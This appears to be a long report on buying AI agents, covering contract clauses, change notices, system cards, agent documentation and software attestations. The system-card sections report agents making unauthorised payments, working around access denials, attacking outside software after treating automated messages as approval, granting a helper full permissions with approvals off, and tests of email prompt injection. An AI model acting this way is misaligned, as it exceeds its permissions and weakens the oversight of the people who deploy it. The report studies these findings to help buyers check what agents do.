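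For the invoice agent, the developer's duties depend on where the model runs. If the developer hosts the model, it receives government invoices and takes on the duties of a subcontractor. The vendor can then hold the developer to those duties by contract, although a small vendor may struggle to get a large developer to sign anything but its standard terms. If the vendor runs a downloaded model on its own servers, the developer never handles the invoices and would probably have no duties under the clause. The vendor can then log everything the model receives and produces, but nobody has promised to tell it about faults the developer discovers later.

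PSC, an association of federal contractors, called it unworkable to pass duties to the developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download (PSC, 2026). A contractor may have no agreement with such a developer beyond a public licence. GSA's final clause does not require contractors to pass the terms on foreign control to developers of fully open models and open-source components, but this exemption does not cover models for which only the weights are published.

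Where compliance depends on how an agency configures the system, the contractor must provide guidance, documentation and the technical means to comply. For example, the vendor can build an approval gate and explain how to set its threshold, but the agency chooses the threshold. A declaration for the invoice agent would ideally combine three signed parts. The developer would name the model version and its retirement date, the vendor would describe the tools, gates and logs, and the agency would confirm the permissions and limits it had set. GSA's clause requires the contractor to collect evidence from its subcontractors, but Zava and Will describe no duty to combine that evidence into one account of the agent.

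### How a declaration goes out of date

A change of model is the most obvious way for a declaration to become false, because the vendor tested only the old model. The new one may be better overall but worse at a particular task, such as spotting mismatched invoices.

An agent's tools can change even when its model does not. Suppose the bank adds recurring payments to the connection that the agent uses. The agent can now set up a monthly payment of $4,000 to a supplier that sent a single bill. Each payment is below the $5,000 threshold, and the vendor's list of possible actions is out of date even though the vendor has not released an update.

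The buyer can also make a declaration false by changing the agent's settings. An accounts manager might raise the threshold to $20,000 to clear a backlog in December and forget to lower it in January. The vendor's tests and documents are still based on the old threshold, and the vendor may have no way of knowing it changed.

GSA's seven-day notice covers only some of these changes. Contractors must report a material change that increases bias, weakens guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes the system less accurate or reliable. The recurring-payment tool might not count, because it adds an ability and leaves existing constraints in place. The raised threshold would not count, because the agency changed it. A vendor might also make an agent more cautious, so that it leaves more invoices in the queue. The vendor could consider this a safety improvement and not report it, even though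 it would delay payments to the agency's suppliers.

The deadline also starts late. As Zava notes, the seven days run from when the contractor identifies the change, so the notice gives no advance warning. Suppose the developer changes the model on a Monday, the vendor finds a problem two weeks later and the notice arrives a week after that. By then the agent will have worked for 15 nights and, at 20 mismatched invoices a night, handled 300 of them. If its failure rate had risen from 0.2% to 2%, it would have wrongly paid about six invoices instead of fewer than one.

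GSA's March draft would have required contractors to give 30 days' notice before adding or materially changing a service provider, or making a planned material change to the AI systems on their list. For agents, this was arguably more valuable than notice of a weakened constraint, because a new provider or system is a clear event, while the vendor judges for itself whether a constraint has become weaker.

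### Notice, a trial of the new model or a fresh declaration

Notice of a change is easy for a vendor to give and prompts the buyer to review the agent again. It can describe how the agent will behave only where the vendor has already found out. GSA requires the notice to describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any harm found. An agency could use that description to decide which lines of a declaration it can no longer rely on.

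Early access to a successor model lets the buyer test it directly. Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the agency 30 days of access to a new major version, or 15 days to a minor one, while the old model still runs. Zava recommends running both models on the same cases and comparing acceptable answers, failed tasks, speed and the cost of each completed task. For the invoice agent, an agency could replay last month's invoices with payments switched off and examine every case where the two models gave different results.

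A 30-day evaluation window helps only a buyer that already has its own tests. Zava writes that "without your own suite, an evaluation window is just a countdown." A small agency with no test cases would spend most of the 30 days collecting them. Access to a new model also doesn't show the buyer the effect of a new tool or a changed setting, unless the buyer tests the whole agent again.

An integrator may be unable to offer even the 30 days, because the developer decides when a model retires. In that case, the final clause requires the contractor to tell the agency within five business days of the developer's notice and to make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available. In a current example from Zava, the AI developer Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that one version of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model would retire on 30 November, 61 days later. An integrator taking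 the full five business days would have told its customers on 7 October, with 54 days left. A 30-day trial would have left 24 days to fix problems, change the agent's instructions and move over. That is feasible for a single invoice agent, but a company with hundreds of agents on the same model would have to do it for all of them at once.

OpenAI had scheduled its evaluation service to shut down the same day, so a buyer that ran its tests there would also have had to replace its testing tools.

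A new declaration commits the vendor to a description of the changed agent, which neither notice nor a trial does. The vendor might change only the date, so a buyer can require it to mark each line as unchanged, changed or retested, and to attach results for any line that depends on the model. For the invoice agent, a new model would require new tests for line 7, which covers mismatched invoices. The payment caps would need only a check that the permissions were the same, because software outside the model enforces them.

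A buyer needs all three, but the contract also has to settle what the agent may do between declarations. The sample declaration lapses when the model changes, but that is of little use if the agent keeps paying invoices as before. The contract could require a person to approve every payment until the buyer accepts a new declaration. The buyer would lose some of the benefit of automation for a few days. The vendor would have a strong reason to deliver the new declaration quickly, since its customer would be paying for an agent that still needed someone to approve its payments.

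### Where the declaration sits in the contract

Another document in the contract can override even an accurate declaration. Koses gives the order of precedence for such conflicts in GSA's contracts for commercial products. The schedule of supplies and services comes first, the vendor's standard terms are in the third of eight groups, and exhibits and attachments are in the seventh. If an agency attaches the invoice declaration as an exhibit, and the vendor's standard terms let the vendor change any feature at will, the standard terms would generally prevail.

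The AI clause only partly solves this problem. According to Wiley's alert, it takes precedence over conflicting terms of service, including those that a user accepts by clicking. But it does not clearly help where the vendor's terms conflict with a declaration that the clause never mentions. An agency should therefore put the important lines, such as the approval threshold and the nightly cap, in the schedule.

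GSA also limits changes to a vendor's standard terms after award. Both sides must agree, in a contract modification, to any change that would reduce the level of service or alter the government's rights. The rule doesn't cover software updates, so a vendor can change what its agent does unattended without changing its terms.

Under the rules Koses describes, GSA's regulation cannot require a contractor to certify something unless a particular statute allows it. A standard federal clause that made every vendor certify its agents' unattended behaviour might therefore need authorization from Congress, or at least careful wording.

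### The European model clauses

In March 2025, a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission released updated voluntary model clauses for public bodies that buy AI. One version is for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who receives public benefits. A lighter version is for other systems, which would probably include the invoice agent. A buyer attaches the clauses to an ordinary contract, which covers matters such as payment and liability.

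The main difference from GSA's approach is when the public body receives the information. In the high-risk version, the supplier delivers the system with technical documentation and instructions for use, and annexes to the contract describe the system and its intended purpose. The public body can therefore compare the agent with a written description from the first day. The annex on intended purpose would also be a good place to list what an agent may do alone, although the clauses predate most public purchases of agents and do not explicitly require such a list.

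European law also requires a new assessment, not just notice, after some changes to a high-risk system. The AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. After such a change, the provider must have the system assessed again, which is closer to the fresh declaration than GSA's seven-day notice is. The provider can reduce this burden by describing planned changes in advance. For an agent whose tools change every month, the reduction would depend largely on how broadly the provider could describe those changes.

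The AI Act also gives integrators some of the help that American contractors said they lacked. Developers of general-purpose models must document the models' capabilities and limits for companies that build on them. A provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. An integrator in Europe can therefore point to a legal duty when it asks a developer for information. Neither duty clearly entitles it to a model's reasoning on a particular invoice, so the hardest part of the integrators' objection remains.

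### Private contracts

Companies rarely publish their contracts for buying agents, so advice to buyers is easier to find than signed terms. Zava advises private buyers to borrow the structure of GSA's clause for their next renewal, but not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power. A furniture retailer cannot make a large software company build a testing interface, but the retailer can ask when the trial period for a new model starts, which version it can test while the old one still runs, and whether it may reject a replacement that fails.

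Zava would also ask an integrator to show the developer's retirement notice beside the integrator's proposed migration dates. This takes the integrator almost no work and lets the buyer see how much of the notice period the integrator has used. A buyer could similarly ask for a list of the functions that each tool connection exposes, and for a new list whenever those functions change.

Some of the most useful terms need no cooperation from the developer, because an integrator controls them through its own software. A retailer can ask the vendor to keep it on a fixed model version for as long as the developer offers one, to switch off new tools by default, and to log changes to the approval settings. Each term prevents a declaration from going out of date unnoticed, which is easier than finding the error afterwards.

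A private buyer can write more specific terms than a government-wide clause can contain. GSA had to write terms for chatbots, document tools and agents at once, so it could hardly include a payment limit. A company buying an invoice agent knows which mistake would hurt it most and can write a term to address that mistake.

### Terms about what an agent may do alone

Very few procurement terms directly require vendors to state which decisions an agent may take without a person. The March draft required a means of "human oversight, intervention, and traceability" and summaries of "decision points", but neither requirement would have made the vendor list the decisions the agent takes alone.

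One rule in the AI Act is much more exact. When a high-risk system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses. The rule specifies the decision, the number of people and what they have to do, so an inspector could check compliance against the records. It covers only one use of AI, where lawmakers already knew which mistake they wanted to prevent.

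A buyer could write a general version in two sentences: "The vendor shall list every action the agent can take without a person's approval, with limits on value and number. The agent shall take no other action unattended." The second sentence makes the list a limit as well as a disclosure. If a bank's new recurring-payment tool let the agent take an unlisted action, the vendor would be in breach as soon as the agent took it unattended, even if no one thought a safeguard had become weaker.

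The vendor of a general office assistant could not list every action the agent might take, but it could list the accounts the agent can log in to, the kinds of message it can send and the most it can spend. If a vendor cannot state even those limits, the buyer has good reason to keep an employee approving the agent's actions.

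## System cards and other published documentation

A buyer too small to negotiate such terms can still read what AI developers publish about their systems. The system card is usually the most detailed of these documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) was first published with the model on 3 September and has since grown to 99 numbered figures. A few of its sections are directly relevant to what an agent built on the model does when nobody is checking.

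### How a developer makes a system card

OpenAI's card describes how the company trained the model and reports tests of harmful requests, health advice, factual errors, dangerous skills in biology and hacking, and alignment, meaning whether the model keeps to what people want and have permitted. Anthropic's cards cover similar topics. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) goes through Anthropic's November card, whose section on agentic safety covers prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to an agent in an email or web page. A company buying an invoice agent would mainly need the parts on alignment and agentic safety.

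Most of the evidence comes from the developer, whose staff give the model tasks, often with simulated tools, and frequently use another AI model to grade the results. Outside testers may have very little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and could read the model's written reasoning on only two of them. At the highest effort setting, that reasoning mentioned a possible test in about half of Apollo's samples. Apollo therefore did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour it found as substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

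Developers also revise cards after publication. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution that a test without failures does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published on launch day, had reported the improved alignment results without that caution. OpenAI also corrected some health scores on 22 September. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after publication, including the model's name on several charts. A buyer who attaches a card to a contract should therefore attach a dated copy rather than a link.

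### What OpenAI measured in GPT-6 Astra

The most useful test for a buyer had the model use realistic email, messaging, browsing, project management and sales software. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking records and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. It ran them with and without a "confirmation policy", instructions that tell the model when to pause for the user's approval, for example before a purchase. OpenAI compared the model with an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol.

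| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, without policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of those below | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Disruption of a service | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Weakened security | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
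| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Getting round a restriction | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

An invoice agent built on Astra would make unauthorised payments less than 4.3% of the time, because most invoices are easier than these tasks. But the difficulties in the test are common in accounts departments, where two suppliers may have nearly the same name and an email may say only "please sort this out". The figure is a reason to test the agent on those cases.

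The policy is on by default for OpenAI's own users. A vendor that builds its own harness around the model has to write its own approval instructions. If it writes none, the column without the policy is the better guide. Even with the policy, the model made some unauthorised transactions. Because the policy is an instruction to the model, it can support only an "is designed not to" claim.

The zeros are harder to interpret because the table omits the number of tests. No destructive actions in 1,000 tests would be reassuring, but none in 50 would be compatible with a true rate of almost 6%.

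OpenAI also tested what the model does when something blocks it, which a declaration for an unattended agent should describe. After an obstacle such as an access-denied error, Astra looked for another way to finish the task in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. In another test, a second AI model reviewed and refused a command, and Astra never tried to get around the refusal. OpenAI ran both tests without its full production safeguards, and the stakes in the first were mostly low.

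The wording of the refusal may explain part of the difference. The reviewing model's message included an instruction not to attempt similar actions, whereas an ordinary error message often shows only that the action was refused. If so, a vendor could make its invoice agent safer with little effort by having the payment system return "Payment refused. Do not try another route" instead of an error code, though it would still need to test whether that worked.

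To estimate how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary work, OpenAI used 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It had Astra generate a new last step for each conversation, while another AI model simulated the tools. A monitoring system flagged 34 of Astra's attempts, or 0.063%, for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged Sol 73 times. At Astra's rate, an agent with 200 tasks a night would do something of this kind about once every eight nights, although the rate may differ for an agent that pays invoices instead of writing software.

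In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would watch for failing code checks, fix them and merge the changes once certain conditions were met. Astra gave the helper every available permission in the connected chat, code and task systems, turned off approval for individual actions and scheduled it to run. The user had asked for an unattended agent, but not for that much access. A buyer that lets one agent configure another should therefore prevent the first agent from changing approval settings.

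The comparison between 34 and 73 flags may make Astra look better than it is. The monitor relies partly on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found elsewhere in the card that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so stated awareness of a possible test does not explain the improvement.

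The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also tested Astra for the card, gave it simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When they excluded it more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, its reasoning identified the messages as automated. The institute could not tell how much of this behavior was due to Astra suspecting a simulation.

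The 27% is perhaps the most worrying number in the card for an agent that works overnight, when the only reply to a request for approval may be an automatic out-of-office email. A vendor can remove the danger by having the payment software, not the model, decide what counts as approval.

### An always-on agent

On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix on dots, its new always-on agents, which run on Astra. Each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud, handles recurring work, follows up by email, text message or Slack, and often passes work to other agents. Because dots have their own harness and a stricter confirmation policy, OpenAI repeated several of the earlier tests and designed new ones. Of the documents discussed here, the appendix is probably the closest to a declaration of unattended behaviour.

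Some of the results are very good. In each of 100 runs, OpenAI sent a dot 500 emails, including 166 attacks meant to make it reveal private information, forward mail or divert payments. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. An attacking AI that kept refining a single email in response to the dot's behaviour also failed in all 2,638 attempts. These results are more relevant to a company worried about forged invoices than a general statement that the model resists prompt injection. They would be more relevant still if some of the attacks had been plausible invoices with a changed account number.

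Other results rest on few cases. OpenAI changed the permissions or scope of a task while a dot was working on it, and the dot responded correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which the permission changed explicitly. By the calculation for tests without failures, 17 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16%. A buyer who plans to rely on telling an agent to stop would want a much larger sample, or a credential that an employee can revoke.

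The least reassuring result came from tests on long series of tasks. A dot received one task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one, and what it was allowed to do often changed along the way without the user saying so. With five tasks in between, it exceeded its authority in 8.6% of samples, for instance by carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. With ten, the rate was 19.7%. OpenAI found no severe breach in either setting.

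An invoice agent that handled 200 invoices in one continuous session would be far outside the range of this test. Two measurements are not enough to estimate the rate at 200, but the direction of the change between them is a good reason to ask the vendor whether the agent starts a new session for each invoice. A declaration that listed only tools and spending limits would not cover any of this.

OpenAI's outside and internal testers also found early weaknesses in how dots asked for confirmation, including when a user had told a dot never to ask. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy and retested selected scenarios. The good results therefore apply to a particular version of the policy as well as a particular model.

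The appendix also gives the public less detail about safeguards than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had when it recommended the launch. OpenAI describes the appendix's account as a summary of the internal report the group used, and left out details that could help attackers.

### The same model under other settings

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of the same model. Fable, for general use, has extra safeguards against certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so a test result for the model is incomplete without the configuration. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the arrangement continued in November, with Mythos open only to organisations that apply for access.

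Added safeguards can also mask a decline from one model to the next. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported that the model was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic contexts, such as prompt injection, but that added safeguards closed the gap in practice. An integrator that moved from 4.7 to 4.8 without those safeguards could have made its agent easier to deceive while truthfully advertising a newer model.

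Sales pages tend to be less informative than system cards. On its page for business customers, OpenAI reports that Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than Sol in an internal test of computer use. From the table in the card, the reductions work out to about 82% without the confirmation policy and 63% with it. The two tests may differ, since OpenAI ran the one on the sales page during training and describes it as covering the hardest business scenarios. In any case, buyers most need the absolute rate, which a relative figure doesn't give them. A reduction of 89% could mean a fall from 20% to 2.2% or from 1% to 0.11%.

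Even a careful system card can leave a reader with too favourable an impression. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6 seemed much more misaligned in everyday use than their cards had suggested. This is one person's experience, not a measurement. But a card can report only the failures its developer thought to test for, and buyers will encounter others in their own work.

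### The 2025 AI Agent Index

OpenAI and Anthropic publish far more documentation than most companies that sell agents. The best evidence on the others is the AI Agent Index (Staufer et al.), which covers 30 agents chosen from 95 candidates. To be included, an agent had to be able to work with little oversight, plan towards a goal, use tools to change things and handle varied tasks. It also had to be publicly available and either widely searched for or made by a prominent company. The index includes 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business work.

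The Index has 45 fields for each agent, covering its developer, abilities, autonomy, use of the web and safety, for a total of 1,350 entries. Seven people filled in the fields, and at least one other person checked every entry. They worked from public material and the companies' corrections and did not test any agent, so the Index is a record of what companies disclose. The number of fields filled in for an agent doesn't show how well it behaves, since an agent with blank fields may have done very well in tests that were never published.

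No information was found for 227 of the 1,350 entries, and 135 of those were among the 240 safety entries. Business platforms had the largest share of empty safety entries (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat applications (44%). This is unfortunate for buyers because business platforms are the most likely to run on a trigger with no employee involved.

Staufer and colleagues found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information on testing by outsiders for 23. Nine had no documented guardrails. The four autonomous agents without a documented stop control were Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. Some of these products may have one, but a buyer would have to ask. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had information in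 only one.

Staufer and colleagues twice list four agents with system cards about the agent rather than the model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. In a case study, however, they count only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having a "dedicated" card, and they do not explain the difference. By the broader count, which matches their summary of the main findings, 26 of the 30 agents had no card of their own.

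All these figures are as of 31 December 2025. The dots appendix is one sign of change since then, but it comes from a company that was already among the most open. It is little evidence of change among the business platforms, which often document compliance with data security standards instead. Such a standard can require the vendor to protect the retailer's customer records, but the certificate would not show the retailer how often the agent refunds the wrong customer.

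### Why a card cannot describe a customer's deployment

HubSpot's Breeze shows that published documents can all be accurate and still omit what a buyer needs to know. Its agents require approval by default, but Staufer and colleagues found that they can act without approval when a trigger starts them.

Suppose the furniture retailer builds its refund agent this way. The model comes from OpenAI, whose system card would report how the model behaved in OpenAI's harness, with OpenAI's confirmation policy. HubSpot uses its own harness, so the rates in the card may not apply to the retailer's agent. HubSpot can document the default, the available tools and how to change the settings, but it does not know in advance that this retailer will start the agent whenever a complaint arrives, give it access to refunds and let it run overnight.

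An employee who read both companies' documents in full would not learn that the agent can issue a $340 refund at 2:10 a.m. without anyone's approval, because only the retailer's own configuration shows this.

HubSpot's published safety material would not fill the gap either. The company uses a protective layer called PurpleLlama around the model and hired PacketLabs to test whether outsiders could break in, but Staufer and colleagues found no published methods or results. Breeze's agents mostly act on a customer's internal databases and tools, which makes it harder for a mistake to spread outside the customer's company, although a mistaken refund would.

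Someone therefore has to document the finished agent. The vendor could fill in most of the document by exporting the customer's triggers, tools and approval settings. The result would resemble the automatic agent card that Elsayed and Jones propose, which they would also connect to test software so that new results appear as the agent changes. The export would at least let the retailer see "starts on: new complaint" and "approval: none" together before switching the agent on.

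### Policies about how a model should behave

Some developers also publish how they want their models to behave, as OpenAI does in the Model Spec it uses in training. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, explains that OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and gave models more room for judgment where their instructions run out. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct is stricter in a way that matters for unattended agents. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, published by THE Journal in September.

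The rules in Microsoft's draft code are statements of intent, and would still accurately describe what Microsoft wanted if one of its models worked around them. A buyer who read "must fail a task" as a description of an existing product would be seriously mistaken, especially since Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Microsoft plans to have a revised version guide development from 2027. By contrast, OpenAI's finding that Astra looked for another way in 19% of runs is a report of conduct, which someone could show to be wrong by repeating the test.

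Astra came out in September, eight weeks before the October revision of OpenAI's Model Spec, so OpenAI did not use the current text to train it. The policy also becomes harder for a buyer to check as it relies more on judgment. A tester can count how often an agent follows "Ask before every payment," but reasonable people may disagree about whether a payment was faithful to the user's intent.

A policy can still help a buyer who tests it. The retailer could test Microsoft's rule about failing a task by blocking the agent's access to a customer's record and seeing whether the agent stops. If it stops in 500 trials, the vendor has evidence for a sentence in the declaration, and the retailer has a rule it can ask to include in the contract.

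### Which documents the law requires

Several laws now require developers to write some of these documents, but mostly about models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before or when it releases such a model, the developer must publish a report, which can be a system card, that includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

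The California law addresses unattended behaviour that could cause catastrophic harm. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model committing a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A developer can comply fully without mentioning smaller risks, such as an agent paying a $4,500 invoice twice.

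New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to follow California's law more closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also applies to developers of the largest models, so it is unlikely to produce documents about an integrator's agent.

The European Union has required developers of general-purpose models to document them since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice, which includes a standard form for describing a model to regulators and to companies that build on it. Under the code, developers of the most capable models also commit to sending the EU's AI Office a report on safety and security. They have to publish a summary of the report only if that is needed to deal with the risks, so a buyer may never see the most relevant findings.

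The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems come much closer to what a buyer of agents needs. The provider must supply instructions to the organisation that uses the system, covering its intended purpose, tested accuracy, foreseeable risks, human oversight arrangements and how to collect its logs. The provider must also keep technical documentation for the authorities, including test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. For an agent that screens job applicants, the instructions would have to explain how a person can step in, which a model's system card could not do.

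These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, so an employer that asks for the instructions today may find that the vendor has not written them. The furniture retailer and the company with the invoice agent probably could not demand them even after that date, because refunds and supplier payments are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

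## Signed attestations and software bills of materials

A large buyer can refuse to buy software until someone at the vendor signs a statement about it, even if no law requires one. The US government did this with ordinary software from 2022 until January 2026. The statements covered how a company develops its software, not what the software does, but they are a useful precedent for anyone who wants vendors to sign statements about agents.

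### What a software producer signed

In 2022, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, issued *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain*, known as M-22-18. The memo required agencies to use only software whose producers attested to following secure development practices from NIST, the US standards institute. The rule applied to cloud services as well as installed programs, and to older products once they had a major new version. A company could vouch for itself, although an agency could require an outside assessment of a critical product.

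OMB gave CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, 120 days to write a standard form, but CISA took almost 18 months. It released the form on 11 March 2024, according to CISA's *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts Now Live* (2024), and opened a website for submissions the same month.

Under CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024), a company's chief executive, or another employee with authority to bind the company, attested that "to the best of my knowledge" it consistently followed four groups of practices. The first was developing software in secure environments, with measures such as multi-factor authentication. The second was making "a good-faith effort" to keep its sources of code trustworthy, and the third was recording where its code came from "to the greatest extent feasible". The fourth was using automated tools to look for vulnerabilities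 before each release and running a programme through which outsiders could report others.

These qualifiers suit a company with thousands of programmers, whose chief executive can't know what each of them did. They would badly weaken a declaration about an agent. A single unapproved payment above $5,000 would prove line 4 of the invoice agent's declaration false. If the vendor had instead written that, to the best of its knowledge, it makes a good-faith effort to prevent such payments, the statement might still be true after fifty of them.

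The form also covered only code that the producer had developed itself. Components from other companies were exempt, even inside the finished product, although the producer still had to take some steps to manage their risks. If an integrator had signed the form for an agent, the attestation probably wouldn't have covered the model.

CISA added that exemption in the final version, after publishing two drafts. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law describes two other changes that followed objections from the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group. CISA let a designated employee sign in place of a top executive, and it required a company to report a lapse only to agencies to which it had submitted the form. The second change was sensible, because agencies share software and a producer may not know who uses it. *What Does CISA's Secure Software Development Form Mean for Contractors?*,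 from the law firm Wiley, notes that CISA also appeared to drop a potential requirement that producers collect attestations from their own suppliers or subcontractors.

A signature covered later versions of the product until the producer gave notice that its practices had changed. This works for development practices, which usually outlast a release, but would work badly for an agent whose failure rate can change with the next model.

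### What a producer could leave open

A company that couldn't attest to every practice could still sell to the government. OMB required it to list the practices it couldn't attest to, describe how it was reducing the risks and draw up a plan with milestones. The purchasing agency had to decide whether that was satisfactory. By the time CISA released the form, the agency also had to ask OMB for an extension or a waiver. Neither the company nor the agency could publish the documents. Instead of signing the form, a company could attach an assessment from an approved outside assessor.

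The option to admit a gap may be the part of the scheme most worth copying for agents. The vendor of the invoice agent could follow its admission about forged invoices with a plan, such as a $500 approval threshold until it finishes the tests in March. A buyer would learn more from this than from a signed form with no exceptions. Confidentiality makes the admission easier, since fraudsters could learn from a published version exactly what to send. But it also means that every other buyer has to ask the same question.

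### Whether the signatures changed anything

In February 2022, NIST recommended that agencies lean towards accepting vendors' self-attestations. A month after OMB adopted the idea, Nextgov's *Agencies Shouldn’t 'Just Trust' Software Vendors' Security Assurances, IG Warns* (2022) reported an inspector general's objection to it.

There is little evidence of what vendors did after signing. The most direct comes from *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), an executive order President Biden signed four days before leaving office. It states that some providers commit to security practices "yet do not fix well-known exploitable vulnerabilities in their software", but gives no names or numbers. The statement is a reason to distrust some commitments, but it doesn't show how many attestations were false or whether companies became more careful once they had to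 sign.

A company could leave a known flaw unfixed for some time without having signed anything false, because the form committed it to dealing with reported vulnerabilities "in a timely fashion" and the company's own policies largely set the timetable.

Biden's order would have produced better evidence. Companies would have submitted supporting records with their attestations. CISA would have checked every form for completeness and compared a sample with the records, and the National Cyber Director would have published the sample results by company and version. The director could also have referred failures to the Attorney General. President Trump cancelled these measures in June 2025 but left the basic form in place, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction* describes the cancelled measures as an attempt to address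 perceived weaknesses in self-attestation.

At the time, the White House complained of "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". Seven months later, OMB used the same words about the original scheme. OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (M-26-05) withdrew M-22-18 and a companion memorandum on 23 January 2026. OMB said the scheme put compliance ahead of real investment in security, kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs, and neglected insecure hardware.

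"Unproven" seems fair, but the government had just cancelled the sampling that might have supplied the proof, and OMB cited no evidence that the form had failed. "Burdensome" is harder to judge. CISA estimated that a response would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, which is trivial for a software company, but that covers only the paperwork. Changing how the company works could cost far more. A company that found the form very expensive may well have had to make such changes, which was the form's purpose.

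Agencies may still require the form, and they may also require by contract that a producer supply a current SBOM on request. Agencies must also keep a complete inventory of their software. Inside Government Contracts, a blog by lawyers at Covington, says it is uncertain whether and how quickly agencies will develop their own processes for evaluating vendors. If many do, a vendor could face a dozen different forms instead of one, even though the reform was meant to reduce paperwork.

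CISA collected signed attestations first and planned to check them later, but the checks never happened. A government that wants attestations about agents should avoid this delay. It could start sampling with the first signature, because an agency can try an unapproved payment of $5,001 on a test account in a few minutes.

### Defence contractors' scores for themselves

The US Department of Defense has asked for more detailed self-assessments from contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information. These contractors must meet 110 NIST security requirements, and since late 2020 many have had to report a score, which starts at 110 and loses one, three or five points for most unmet requirements. A score is more informative than a signature on a fixed list because it can show partial compliance, but for most contractors nobody outside the company checked the score.

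MeriTalk reported that the department's inspector general audited ten academic and research contractors and found that they did not consistently implement the required controls on networks that held such information. The sample was small, and university laboratories may have weaker security than large arms manufacturers. The finding also concerns missing controls, so it cannot show how far contractors overstated their scores. But it suggests that a contractual duty is not enough to make contractors comply.

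By then the department had begun work on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which started to appear in contracts in November 2025. The programme keeps self-assessment for less sensitive work and uses outside or government assessors for more sensitive work. A contractor that could lose business over a low score has a reason to read each requirement generously. An outside assessor has less reason to, but still has some, because the contractor usually pays the assessor.

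The defence programme thus moved towards outside checks less than three months before OMB dropped the civilian mandate. A company buying agents could combine both approaches, accepting a vendor's own declaration for an agent that only reads files and paying for an outside test of one that moves money.

### How a program writes a bill of materials

Unlike an attestation, an SBOM isn't affected by anyone's optimism, because a program called a generator writes it. The generator scans a project's folders for files that record which packages, or ready-made pieces of code, the software uses. These files include manifests, in which developers may ask for any recent version of a package, and lockfiles, which record the exact version of every package, including packages that other packages need. Some generators also look up details such as the licence in an online registry. The generator then writes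 an entry for each package in a standard format, usually SPDX or CycloneDX.

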